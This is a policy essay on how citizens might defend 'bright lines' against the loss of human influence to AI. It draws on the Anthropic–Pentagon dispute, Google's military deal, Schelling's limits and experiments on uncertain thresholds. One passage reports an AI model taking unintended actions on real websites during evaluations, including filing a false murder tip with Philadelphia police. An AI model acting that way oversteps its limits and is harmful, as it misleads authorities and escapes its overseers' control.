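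Before the deadline passed, employees of rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same demands. The letter had more than 200 signatures by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. When Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting the company within hours.

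These employees worked for companies that could win the business Anthropic was losing, so their objections were better evidence of a possible joint challenge than Anthropic's own.

Their employers behaved more like the beneficiary in a single round of the game. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the companies had refused together, the Pentagon would have had to give up the leading American models or change its demand. Once one company had agreed, the others had more to lose by refusing,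 and their refusal was less likely to work.

Altman said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on mass surveillance. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no proof. Outsiders could therefore tell that OpenAI had signed an agreement, but not whether the company had crossed its own red lines.

Customers reacted anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics started a campaign to persuade people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent, according to TechRadar's *'It just looked opportunistic and sloppy'*, though that could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. On 2 March, three days after Altman announced the deal, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) described added wording that barred domestic surveillance, including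 with personal data bought from companies. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

The Pentagon did not withdraw its demand, and the courts have so far disagreed about the punishment. Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing in October, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

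### Whether different camps agreed

Polls about the Anthropic dispute repeat the pattern that Carey and colleagues found in attitudes to democracy: the parties agree more on a principle than on whether a particular act violates it. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, found that 73 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government objected, a gap of 8 points. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 57 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called the punishment an overreach by the government, a gap of 18 points.

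Another difficulty was that, as DW reported, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating terms to the military. Someone could therefore oppose both practices and still side with Hegseth, because the dispute was partly about who should have the final say.

There was some agreement across party lines. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reported that former defence and intelligence officials from both parties had asked Congress to investigate the designation. Anthropic also did not become a strongly partisan brand. In a May survey of company reputations, Axios (2026) found that Republicans' and Democrats' ratings differed by only 1 point for Anthropic, compared with 12 points for OpenAI. But ratings also depend on things like whether people like a company's products,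 so they are weak evidence of how many people would defend Anthropic's limits.

### Google's quieter deal

Google signed a similar agreement with the Pentagon in late April, apparently with weaker terms than OpenAI's. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes wording that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A lawyer it cites says that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. Google also has no right to veto lawful military decisions and apparently must remove safeguards that interfere with them.

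Employees had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes the effort in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He posted a call to support Anthropic in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. The reactions showed them that others agreed and showed him whom to approach privately. He and a few friends then collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean in a day or two. More than 600 employees later signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified military work.

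According to Turner, senior managers had assured staff that Google would not accept such terms. When it did, employees learned of the deal from news stories they shared in group chats. The letter drew around a thousand signatures, but many staff did not know about the deal, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted in Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. In May, staff sought union recognition in a bid that would cover around 1,000 people at DeepMind's London office, Fortune (2026) reported. Google kept the deal despite these protests and the resignations of two engineers, Turner and Sofia Liguori. Liguori had held a sick-out on her own the day after the news and resigned in October, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

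OpenAI therefore faced a larger backlash over what seem to be stricter terms. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, since Altman announced his deal himself while people were following the dispute with Anthropic, whereas Google kept quiet. OpenAI also acted first, and by April people may have become used to such agreements. Consumers could punish OpenAI by downloading a different chatbot, while leaving Google might mean giving up their email and phone. This comparison isn't enough to separate these explanations, but they all suggest that the second company to cross a line will meet less resistance than the first.

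### The same challenge eight years apart

Google's employees had won a similar fight in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it removed in February 2025.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that staff have less influence now. Layoffs have made them easier to intimidate, and companies hope that AI may replace some engineers. Google also closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against a contract with Israel, according to Transformer. In the terms of the game, employees had more to lose from a challenge and found it harder to communicate.

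This is the closest real example of the declining leverage described above, because similar groups resisted similar demands from the same employer. But Google's situation had also changed. In 2018 it risked losing one contract by giving in to its staff. By 2026 it had seen the government try to shut Anthropic out of military business, and it knew that competitors had already accepted the terms. The result might have been the same even if engineers had been as hard to replace as before.

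The 2018 victory still had some effect. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff protests. The employees' brief supporting Anthropic added to their concern. A successful challenge can make people wary years later, as Weingast's argument requires, although here it only delayed the deal.

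Turner judged that Google could easily do without 100 ordinary engineers but not without a few stars, and he hoped that Dean would threaten to leave. This resembles Mohseni's point that leverage belongs to those who control something nobody else can supply. It also meant that Turner's plan depended on Dean. Dean signed the brief, but Turner doubts that he used his full influence against the deal. He left Google by August, with no public indication that the contract was the reason.

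Joint action also failed among people who agreed. The day after the ultimatum, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was holding a conference in Paris. According to Turner, attendees backed a supportive statement almost unanimously by show of hands, and the association's leaders promised to poll the members. No poll or statement followed. Turner is a disappointed participant and may have missed good reasons for caution, but the episode suggests that agreement is of little use when a group has two days to act and hasn't already decided what to do.

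### An AI minister and a false police tip

The Pentagon dispute was about what people would do with AI, so Albania is a more direct example of a government handing a function to an AI system. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, publicly named a system called Diella "minister" for public procurement and promised it would rid government tenders of corruption. Opposition lawmakers called the appointment unconstitutional and protested in parliament, but Rama's majority approved his government's programme.

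The two camps did not see the same violation. Albanians have long complained of rigged tenders, so a voter could reasonably welcome a system that promised to take tendering away from officials. Rama also said that decisions would move to Diella step by step, so the loss of human authority, unlike the appointment, had no specific date. He remained legally responsible for the system. An opponent could therefore call the minister a dangerous precedent, while a supporter could call it a piece of software with a title. In December, prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders, which people could recognise as a possible crime whatever they thought about AI.

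An event in Philadelphia came closer to a loss of control. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In July, one version had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip unacceptable.

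This event does well on agreement, since hardly anyone would defend a false murder tip, but badly on visibility, because the public learned of it only when the company disclosed it. There was also little for people to do together, as the tip had been marked as spam and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. When a company reports its own mistake and responds to it, people have less reason to organise, which is usually good. But if the public depends on such reports, a company could avoid a challenge altogether by keeping quiet.

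### A decline with no event

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 percent between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges. Press reports linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. If that is right, tens of thousands of young people gave up a route into one of the most influential professions without a strike, a boycott or even a well-known petition.

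Each student made a private decision, often a sensible one. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so most presumably chose another subject. Employers broke no promise by hiring fewer beginners. Enrolment in the field also fell after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s and later recovered, so it is reasonable to see the latest decline as another cycle. Even people who regard the decline as a loss would not know whom to ask to reverse it.

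Better information about one another would not have helped students much either, because choosing a degree is not the kind of coordination game Weingast described. A student has less reason to enrol when she expects others to, because they will compete with her for the same few jobs. If thousands had enrolled together in protest, employers would have had more applicants to choose from. To exert pressure, students would have to demand something from a government, such as publicly funded training posts.

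### Familiar wrongs as substitutes

Most of the people who acted together were responding to wrongs that long predate AI. Writers and actors defended their pay, jobs and control over their own likenesses. Anthropic won in San Francisco on the grounds that the government had punished it for its criticism, which would have been unlawful whatever the company sold. Liguori resigned because she did not want to help a company whose technology would kill people.

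Surveillance was an especially effective rallying point. In a poll by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53 percent of voters opposed forcing AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations, and 66 percent, including 52 percent of Republicans, opposed it for analysing citizens' personal data. OpenAI's amendment after the backlash also dealt with surveillance. Albania's minister raised the question of human authority more directly than any of these events, but people divided over the minister by party. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly since some became famous because people responded to them, but they suggest that someone seeking broad support should start from a wrong that people already recognise.

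Such a wrong is a better stand-in for the slower loss when it is hard to take away people's influence without committing it. Autonomous weapons meet this standard fairly well. Many people think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, and a rule requiring human soldiers to take part in that decision also preserves their ability to refuse an order. That ability is a check on a ruler, and the rule would protect it even if its supporters cared only about the ethics of war.

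Limits on surveillance are a weaker substitute. They help citizens organise without fear of retaliation, but a government that respected everyone's privacy could still replace its officials with AI and stop depending on taxes from labour. Similarly, rules against deception wouldn't stop people from handing decisions to an AI system, because they may do so even if it is completely honest.

Job loss looks like the closest match, since work is one of the main things people can withhold. But the public tends to notice dismissals, and an employer can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, a tenth of its remaining staff leave each year for ordinary reasons, and it gives their work to AI instead of hiring replacements. After ten years it has about 350 employees and has never broken a rule against mass layoffs.

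## Choose where to draw a bright line

A rule against mass layoffs is meant to protect the influence people have because they are needed at work, and it fails if layoffs are a poor measure of how much of that influence they have lost. To avoid this mismatch, someone drawing a line has to decide what to protect, which observable act will signal its loss, whether to forbid that kind of act or set a numerical limit, and how far ahead of the danger to place the line. It helps to decide in that order because each choice narrows the next.

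### What to protect and what to watch

No single line could protect all human influence. The parts most worth protecting are the ones people would need to recover the rest, such as elections that can remove a government, courts that can rule against it and soldiers who can refuse an order. Voters could still change the law if AI systems came to choose most of the music people hear, but if AI systems staffed the army, voters might be unable to change anything its commander wanted to keep.

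The line must then be drawn at an act that outsiders can observe. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe an arms-control treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent test yet, because researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot produce evidence about a system's likely behaviour that all experts would accept.

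A ban on AI systems with hidden loyalties would therefore be a poor bright line, however important its aim. Specialists could not reliably tell whether someone had broken it, and citizens would have to rely on the specialists' judgment. Official acts are much easier to observe. When a legislature passes a statute, a minister signs an appointment or a judge sends someone to prison, the act has a date and usually a name attached.

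The observable act is only a proxy for what the line protects, and people who want to get around the line will look for ways to satisfy the rule without providing that protection. A rule that a human official must sign every deportation order is easy to check, but the signature protects nobody if the official cannot refuse. Requiring that she have the power to refuse and give her reasons in writing makes the rule harder to evade, but also less simple.

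### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule settles most cases in advance, whereas a standard leaves them for a court to decide afterwards. But applying the rule also produces more mistakes. The speed limit penalises a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road and permits a reckless one to do 45 in fog. A sensible judge applying the standard would get both cases right.

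Citizens who need to act together usually cannot wait that long. If a law forbade AI to have "undue influence" over welfare payments, the government's supporters and opponents could argue for years about what was undue. If it instead barred agencies from stopping a person's payments unless a named official had decided to, they would have less to argue about. Some partisans would still excuse a breach, as Krishnarajan's experiments suggest, but they would have to do so openly.

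A short rule can still be a standard. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for a list of AI prohibitions brief enough for anyone to remember. He points out that AI companies' published principles are too long for the public to notice when someone violates them. This is a good argument for publicity, but some of his examples, such as "Do not cause harm" and "Do not exploit the vulnerable", are standards. If an AI system denies a loan to a man who would have defaulted, people who remember the rule against harm can still disagree about whether the system harmed him or protected him.

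Reif's examples are also mostly rules for how AI systems should behave. Citizens can only enforce a line that binds a person or an organisation they can vote out, sue or stop buying from.

### Why "none" holds better than "some"

Schelling (1980) thought that limits hold best when they mark a difference in kind. His main example in *The Strategy of Conflict* was poison gas. In the Second World War, the main opponents in Europe refrained from using it against each other's armies, with little negotiation. Schelling listed compromises they might have reached instead, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only by defending forces. Some might have been fairer or more sensible, but "no gas" avoided questions about how much, where and when, and neither side had to guess which compromise the other had in mind.

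Schelling concluded that when agreements are reached without full communication, their terms must differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree. The Yalu River, between North Korea and China, was such a limit during the Korean War. The United States did not bomb air bases in China. *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005) recounts that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that their missions started on the permitted side of the river.

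Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the argument, because by about 1960 engineers could make them less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Someone who cared only about destruction would have drawn the line at a certain explosive power. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to break it down. In 1964 President Johnson disagreed, saying there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He also pointed to 19 years in which no nation had used one. Schelling valued those years because they made the next use harder to justify.

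Keeping such a line means giving up some useful things on the forbidden side. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon designed to kill people with less damage to buildings. Opponents argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, which would blur the line. In the 1970s, specialists even dismissed a proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. Schelling never heard anyone argue against it in detail, because the objection seemed too obvious to state.

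The historical evidence for Schelling's argument is weaker than its logic. Fear of retaliation also discouraged both gas and nuclear attacks, and Japan did use gas in China, which could do little to retaliate in kind. Schelling acknowledged that luck might explain part of the nuclear record. These cases show that a line between "none" and "some" can last for decades when crossing it is dangerous, but not how long it would have lasted if crossing it had been safe.

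A single violation can also weaken such a line. Schelling expected that the first use of atomic weapons in a limited war would largely discredit the limit for later wars. Someone who dislikes a line can therefore break it in a case where little is at stake. Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff apparently saw a possible nuclear strike to relieve French troops at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly as a way to make such weapons acceptable. A government that wanted AI systems to command police could similarly start with parking enforcement, where few people would object.

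For AI, this favours drawing lines around things that nobody does yet. A ban on AI judges in criminal trials can cover every case while no court uses them. Once AI has decided thousands of minor cases, the ban would have to start at some level of seriousness, and people would disagree about which.

### What people need from a rule they enforce together

Hadfield and Weingast worked out which features a rule needs when no police enforce it. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with a seller who can cheat them, and each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating. Only a boycott by both buyers costs the seller enough to deter him. The buyers therefore need an institution to decide which of the seller's acts count as cheating, and both must know that they both follow its decisions. The institution could be a court, a merchant guild or, as in medieval Iceland, an official called the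 Law Speaker.

The rule has to be public, so that each buyer can expect the other to know of a breach. It also has to be clear enough to give one answer, and somebody must have the authority to settle doubtful cases. A rule that seems clear enough to any one reader may be too vague for joint action, especially when many people have to join. If a response needs ten groups, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of reading an act as a breach, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. If a clearer rule raised each group's chance to 99 percent, the chance of all ten agreeing would rise to about 90 percent.

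Stability matters because buyers who join a boycott give something up now and benefit later. If they expect the rule to change next year, they have little reason to defend it today. This is a problem for rules about AI, which lawmakers may want to revise every time the technology changes.

A rule must be general because nobody can list every future case. People have to be able to apply it to new situations and expect others to apply it the same way. For example, a requirement that a human judge decide the sentence covers any system that might replace the judge, while a ban on "large language models" in sentencing would leave open what to do about the next kind of AI.

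Hadfield and Weingast add that the institution must be neutral, reason in public and hear evidence from the people affected, so that they can predict its later rulings. If a buyer's help is essential, the rule must also protect enough of what she cares about to make defending it worthwhile for her. For a bright line on AI, the essential people might be civil servants, software engineers or a company's customers, and a drafter should ask what each group would gain from defending it.

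### Evidence that clarity matters

Balanced-budget rules in American states offer a rare chance to compare clear rules with strictly enforced ones. Forty-nine states have such a rule, and most date from the 1840s, after nine states had defaulted on their debts. Yet a state's highest court appears to have ruled only once, in New Jersey in 2004, that the state broke its own rule. Kelemen and Teo (2014), in *Law, Focal Points, and Fiscal Discipline in the United States*, argue that states follow these rules because they fear investors. When a state visibly breaks its rule, every investor can see that the others are likely to demand higher interest, so they all do so at once.

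Their model shows why clarity would help. Each investor combines her own research on a state's finances with the public signal that the budget rule provides. The weight she gives the public signal is

α / (α + β(1 − π))

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of her own research, and π, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about what other investors do. If the signal and her research are equally precise and she ignores other investors, she gives the signal a weight of one half. If π is 0.5, the weight rises to two thirds, because she knows the others see the same signal. Making the signal four times as precise raises it to 89 percent, and making it a quarter as precise lowers it to 33 percent. Investors with a vague rule rely on their own research and act at different times.

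The model represents shared attention better than it does a bright line. Its investors adjust their lending smoothly as the signal changes, and no equation makes them react sharply when a state passes a particular point.

The working-paper version, *Law, Focal Points and Fiscal Discipline* (Kelemen and Teo, 2013), analyzes 521 observations of state bond ratings from 1990 to 1999, on a scale from 0 to 5. Kelemen and Teo used an existing index to score how strict each state's rule was from 0 to 10. They measured clarity by counting how many of five features a state's budget process had, including standard accounting, binding revenue forecasts and a single spending bill.

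Kelemen and Teo found that both clarity and strictness were associated with better ratings, after controlling for unemployment, income, debt and other factors. They then used a model in which the effect of each could depend on the other. In states with strict rules, the estimated chance of a top rating rose from about 20 percent at the lowest clarity score to 75 percent at the highest. In states with lax rules, it rose from 24 to just under 36 percent. They conclude that clarity matters more than legal enforcement, and that stricter enforcement does not help when a rule is unclear.

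Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the simpler estimate, a typical difference in strictness between states was associated with about four times as large a ratings difference as a typical difference in clarity was. The combined estimate implies that clarity was associated with better ratings only where strictness exceeded about 7.25, close to the average of 7.5. This is hard to reconcile with the reported rise in ratings in states with lax rules. The finding that strictness lowers ratings depends on states with a clarity score of zero, and even there the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The clarity score also measures how transparent a state's budget is, which rating agencies may reward whether or not the balanced-budget rule is clear.

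Kelemen and Teo also describe California in 2009, when a deadlocked legislature failed to balance the budget and the state paid some creditors with IOUs. Rating agencies downgraded its bonds, and the extra interest investors demanded reached a record 1.72 percentage points. Nobody talked of going to court, and the legislature soon passed a balanced budget. This fits their account, although lenders would probably worry about a state that had run out of cash, whatever its budget rules. The evidence suggests that clear rules and strict enforcement work best together.

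Their European comparison is useful for drafting because it shows that a numerical limit can be unclear when the quantity it limits is hard to measure. The EU's Fiscal Compact of 2012 limits a country's structural deficit, in most cases to 0.5 percent of gross domestic product. A structural deficit is adjusted for the business cycle, so economists have to estimate it and often disagree. The treaty also allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances".

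### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Nobody knows at what point a loss of human influence becomes irreversible, and experiments on climate cooperation suggest that such uncertainty can cause cooperation to fail. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, at €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Each contributed chip earned every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

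Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that the computer would draw it from a range around 150, with every value equally likely.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

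Incentives explain the collapse between the second and third rows. Suppose the group is on track to contribute just enough to be safe, and one player considers keeping a €1 chip. She would gain €0.95, since she would give up the €0.05 the chip returns to her. If the range is 10 chips wide, one missing chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so she contributes. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip adds only 5 points, or €0.75, so she keeps it. The break-even width is 15.8 chips.

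*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which some groups learned more about a threshold as they played. Groups of six played ten rounds, and most began by knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Groups that knew the exact threshold of $120 throughout had a 90 percent probability of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for those that never learned more. The probability was 38 percent for groups given the wider range halfway through and 61 percent for those given the narrower one, though with only ten groups in each condition, the increase to 61 percent could be due to chance. Better forecasts of when AI becomes dangerous may therefore do little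 for cooperation unless they are very precise.

An agreed line can supply some of the missing certainty. People who disagree about whether the danger begins when AI makes 40 or 80 percent of a government's decisions can still agree that no AI system may order an arrest. But while groups that missed the threshold in these experiments automatically lost money, crossing an agreed line carries no automatic penalty, so people have to create one. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise conclude that countries facing a very uncertain threshold need some means of enforcement, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

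### How far ahead to place the line

When the possible loss is large enough, a group does best by aiming for the cautious end of the range, as the students should have done. A line against loss of influence has to come even earlier, because people need time to respond while they still have something to withhold.

In the earlier illustration, where the cost of resistance grew by 25 percent a year, a joint challenge was last worthwhile in year 8. Suppose outsiders need a year to confirm that someone has crossed the line and another year to organise. A response is then worthwhile only if the crossing happens by year 6. If the cost grew by 50 percent a year, the last worthwhile year would be year 4, and the crossing would have to happen by year 2. Nobody knows the true rate, which is a reason to plan for a fast one.

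If a line is placed very early, people have to give up useful things for longer, and whoever crosses it first can truthfully say that no harm came of it. Many will agree, and people may never respect the line again. The best early lines therefore prohibit acts that few people have any reason to commit yet.

Two lines may work better than one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through a game, which modestly improved their chances of reaching the final target. A city might similarly forbid AI systems to use force and, as an earlier line, require a public vote before police buy any system capable of it.

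### Five candidate lines

The ratings in this table are judgments, and they assume that a country adopts each line on its own.

| Line | Visible to outsiders? | Cost of keeping it | Ease of evasion | Human influence it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | Poorly, since command systems are secret | Low | Moderate, through AI advice | Narrow but vital |
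| No AI system may hold public office | Very well | Low | Easy, through a human figurehead | Little |
| No legal personhood for AI | Well, since it takes a law or ruling | Low now, possibly higher later | Moderate, through companies | Moderate |
| A human must decide to take away liberty or benefits | Well, to the person affected | High | Easy if officials only sign | Large |
| Humans must make up a minimum share of some workforce, such as the police | Only through statistics | High and rising | Easy, by relabelling jobs | Potentially the largest |

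The nuclear line has wide appeal and requires people to give up almost nothing, because hardly anyone wants a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But citizens could not see a government cross the line and might learn of the change only after a launch. Rival governments, which have intelligence services and can retaliate, are better placed to enforce it. The line would also cover almost no everyday decisions.

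A ban on AI office-holders has the opposite weakness. An AI mayor would be easy to notice, but a human mayor could follow an AI system's advice on every decision without breaking the ban. Albania's AI "minister" has already shown that the line can blur. The ban would be more useful if it covered powers as well as titles, for instance by forbidding officials to delegate the final award of a public contract to an AI system.

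Legal personhood would let an AI system own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Systems with these rights could accumulate resources that no human owned, which would make them less dependent on people in the sense of Mohseni's model. A line against AI personhood meets the test for early placement, because a legislature or court would have to grant personhood openly and few businesses need it today. Its main weakness is that companies are already legal persons. A company whose only director does whatever an AI system recommends would comply with the rule, though the director could still be held responsible.

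Requiring a human decision before the state takes away someone's liberty or income protects influence where people feel its loss most directly. It also makes the person affected a witness, who can demand to know who decided. The cost depends on how the line is worded. If an agency handles a million claims a year and a human spends ten minutes on each, it needs about 100 full-time officials. If AI may approve claims but only a human may refuse one, and a fifth of claims fail, the agency needs about 20. The narrower line is easier to defend because it requires far fewer staff, and it still covers every case in which a citizen loses.

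A minimum human share would come closest to preserving people's ability to withhold their labour. But it is the only candidate that depends on a number, and nobody could explain why 30 percent of police officers should be human rather than 29. A force could also meet the quota by giving its human officers the paperwork and sending machines on patrol. A better version would require every armed patrol to include a human officer with the power to stop it. That would make the line a difference in kind rather than degree, and residents could check it by looking.

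### A number that failed

The best-known line in AI law is set at 10²⁶ training operations (individual arithmetic steps). In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure to define the "frontier" models they regulate. The threshold was reasonable at the time because more training computation had generally produced more capable models, developers could measure computation before they knew what a model could do, and by most estimates no released model had reached the line.

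Developers then learned to get more from each operation, so the fixed threshold stopped tracking the capability it stood for. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most of that year's Claude models fell below the threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need only about a twenty-seventh as many three years later.

It was also hard to see when a company had crossed the threshold. Outsiders have to estimate how much computation went into a model unless the developer publishes the figure. Even if every figure had been public, few people would have known why 10²⁶ mattered or felt that a company had wronged them by exceeding it.

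The lawmakers were choosing which companies should file safety documents, and a rough threshold can do that without rallying the public. Once a developer has one model above the threshold, some of its duties apply to the whole company. California's law also requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. But a fixed threshold gradually stops serving its purpose, and annual revisions by experts remove the stability that joint enforcement needs. Governments may still have good reasons to monitor computing power, but it is a poor place for a line that the public is supposed to defend.

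A line on what people let AI do goes out of date more slowly. If a law allows only humans to sentence people to prison, a more efficient model does not change what the law forbids.

### Losing influence between the lines

Bright lines may protect the wrong things. A country could keep human ministers, human judges and human control of its nuclear weapons while its citizens lost their jobs, their bargaining power and most of their say over what the government did. On this view, anything distinct enough to be a bright line is too narrow to matter, because citizens would keep losing influence in ways it doesn't cover.

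A rough calculation shows how far the objection holds. Suppose people exercise influence through ten equally important channels, bright lines fully protect three of them, and the other seven each lose 10 percent of their remaining influence every year. After ten years, even if nobody has crossed a line, people have about 54 percent of their original influence, compared with 35 percent if they had drawn no lines. Protecting three channels may also speed up the loss in the other seven, because governments and companies that cannot replace people in the protected channels have more reason to replace them in the rest. Citizens who see that no line has been crossed may also conclude that nothing is wrong.

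What happens next depends on which three channels they protected. If these were ceremonial offices, people have kept only the appearance of control. If they were free elections, courts that can overrule the government and police who can refuse to fire on a crowd, people can still use them to regain some of the channels they lost. The objection is therefore strongest against lines chosen mainly because they are easy to see, such as a ban on AI ministers. It is weaker against requiring a human to make decisions about people's liberty or a human officer in every armed patrol. These lines are harder to maintain, but they keep people in positions where they can refuse.

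## Get the line publicly agreed before it is crossed

Suppose a law requires a human officer in every armed patrol, and the government sends out a patrol with only machines. Most residents might think this is wrong but still stay home, because each doubts that the others would protest. To protest, each has to expect the others' support. They should preferably expect it before the first such patrol, because afterwards the government's supporters will have had time to settle on an excuse.

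Leaders of rival parties can create this expectation by signing a pact, which shows each side's followers that the other side has accepted the limit too. People can also quote the wording of a constitution or treaty, and customers can hold a company to its public pledge. Ceremonies renew the expectation. When a president takes the oath of office before a crowd, everyone present sees that everyone else has heard the promise, even though they learn nothing new about the constitution. Repetition matters because younger citizens never saw the original agreement.

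### Spain's pact after Franco

In 2004, Weingast described Spain's transition to democracy as a case in which rivals agreed on a shared limit. When the dictator Francisco Franco died in November 1975, many Spaniards still remembered the civil war of 1936 to 1939. Much of the left wanted a republic and a reckoning with the old regime, while much of the right, including many army officers, feared revenge and expropriation. Either camp might have let a government abuse the other, as the beneficiary does in Weingast's game.

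Their leaders reduced this danger by trading concessions in public. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez, who had made his career under Franco, legalised the Communist Party in April 1977, and the party's leaders accepted the monarchy and the national flag. After free elections in June, parliament passed an amnesty that covered both the dictatorship's opponents and its officials. The main parties signed the Moncloa Pacts, which exchanged wage restraint for tax and social reforms. The committee that drafted the constitution included a Communist, a Catalan nationalist and Manuel Fraga, a former Franco minister. In December 1978 about 88 percent of those who voted approved the constitution.

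On 23 February 1981 some 200 civil guards stormed Spain's parliament and held the lawmakers at gunpoint. King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night in uniform and said he had ordered the army to uphold the constitution. The plotters surrendered the next day. Later that week more than a million people marched in Madrid, with the conservative leader Manuel Fraga and the Communist leader Santiago Carrillo in the front row. Conservatives who might once have welcomed a coup against the left were publicly treating this one as a violation of a limit they shared with the left.

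However, the march came after the danger had passed, and the king's authority over the officers probably did more to stop the coup that night than anything citizens had agreed. Spain also wanted to join the European Economic Community, which admitted only democracies. And the pact neither included everyone nor benefited everyone. Fewer than half of Basque voters took part in the referendum, and the separatist group ETA went on killing for three more decades. The amnesty denied victims of the dictatorship the chance to see those responsible tried.

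Spain's leaders could agree partly because each side feared what the other would do with the state. Rival parties have the same reason to agree now on who may command AI-run police. A governing party that expects to lose an election within ten years has little to gain from building an AI-run police force that its opponents will inherit. Agreement is easiest while neither side knows who will be in office when the technology is ready. The parties don't have this reason to agree on a limit on replacing office workers, because such a limit wouldn't protect either party from the other.

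### Why anyone keeps a written promise

A pact does not enforce itself. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asked why powerful people ever obey constitutional rules that constrain them. Ulysses resisted the Sirens because his crew had tied him to a mast, but a political community has no obvious equivalent of the rope. A popular president and most of the country may believe that winning a war requires breaking a rule. Lawyers usually answer that the courts would stop him, but Levinson points out that this doesn't explain why people with "money and guns" obey judges "armed only with gavels", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson.

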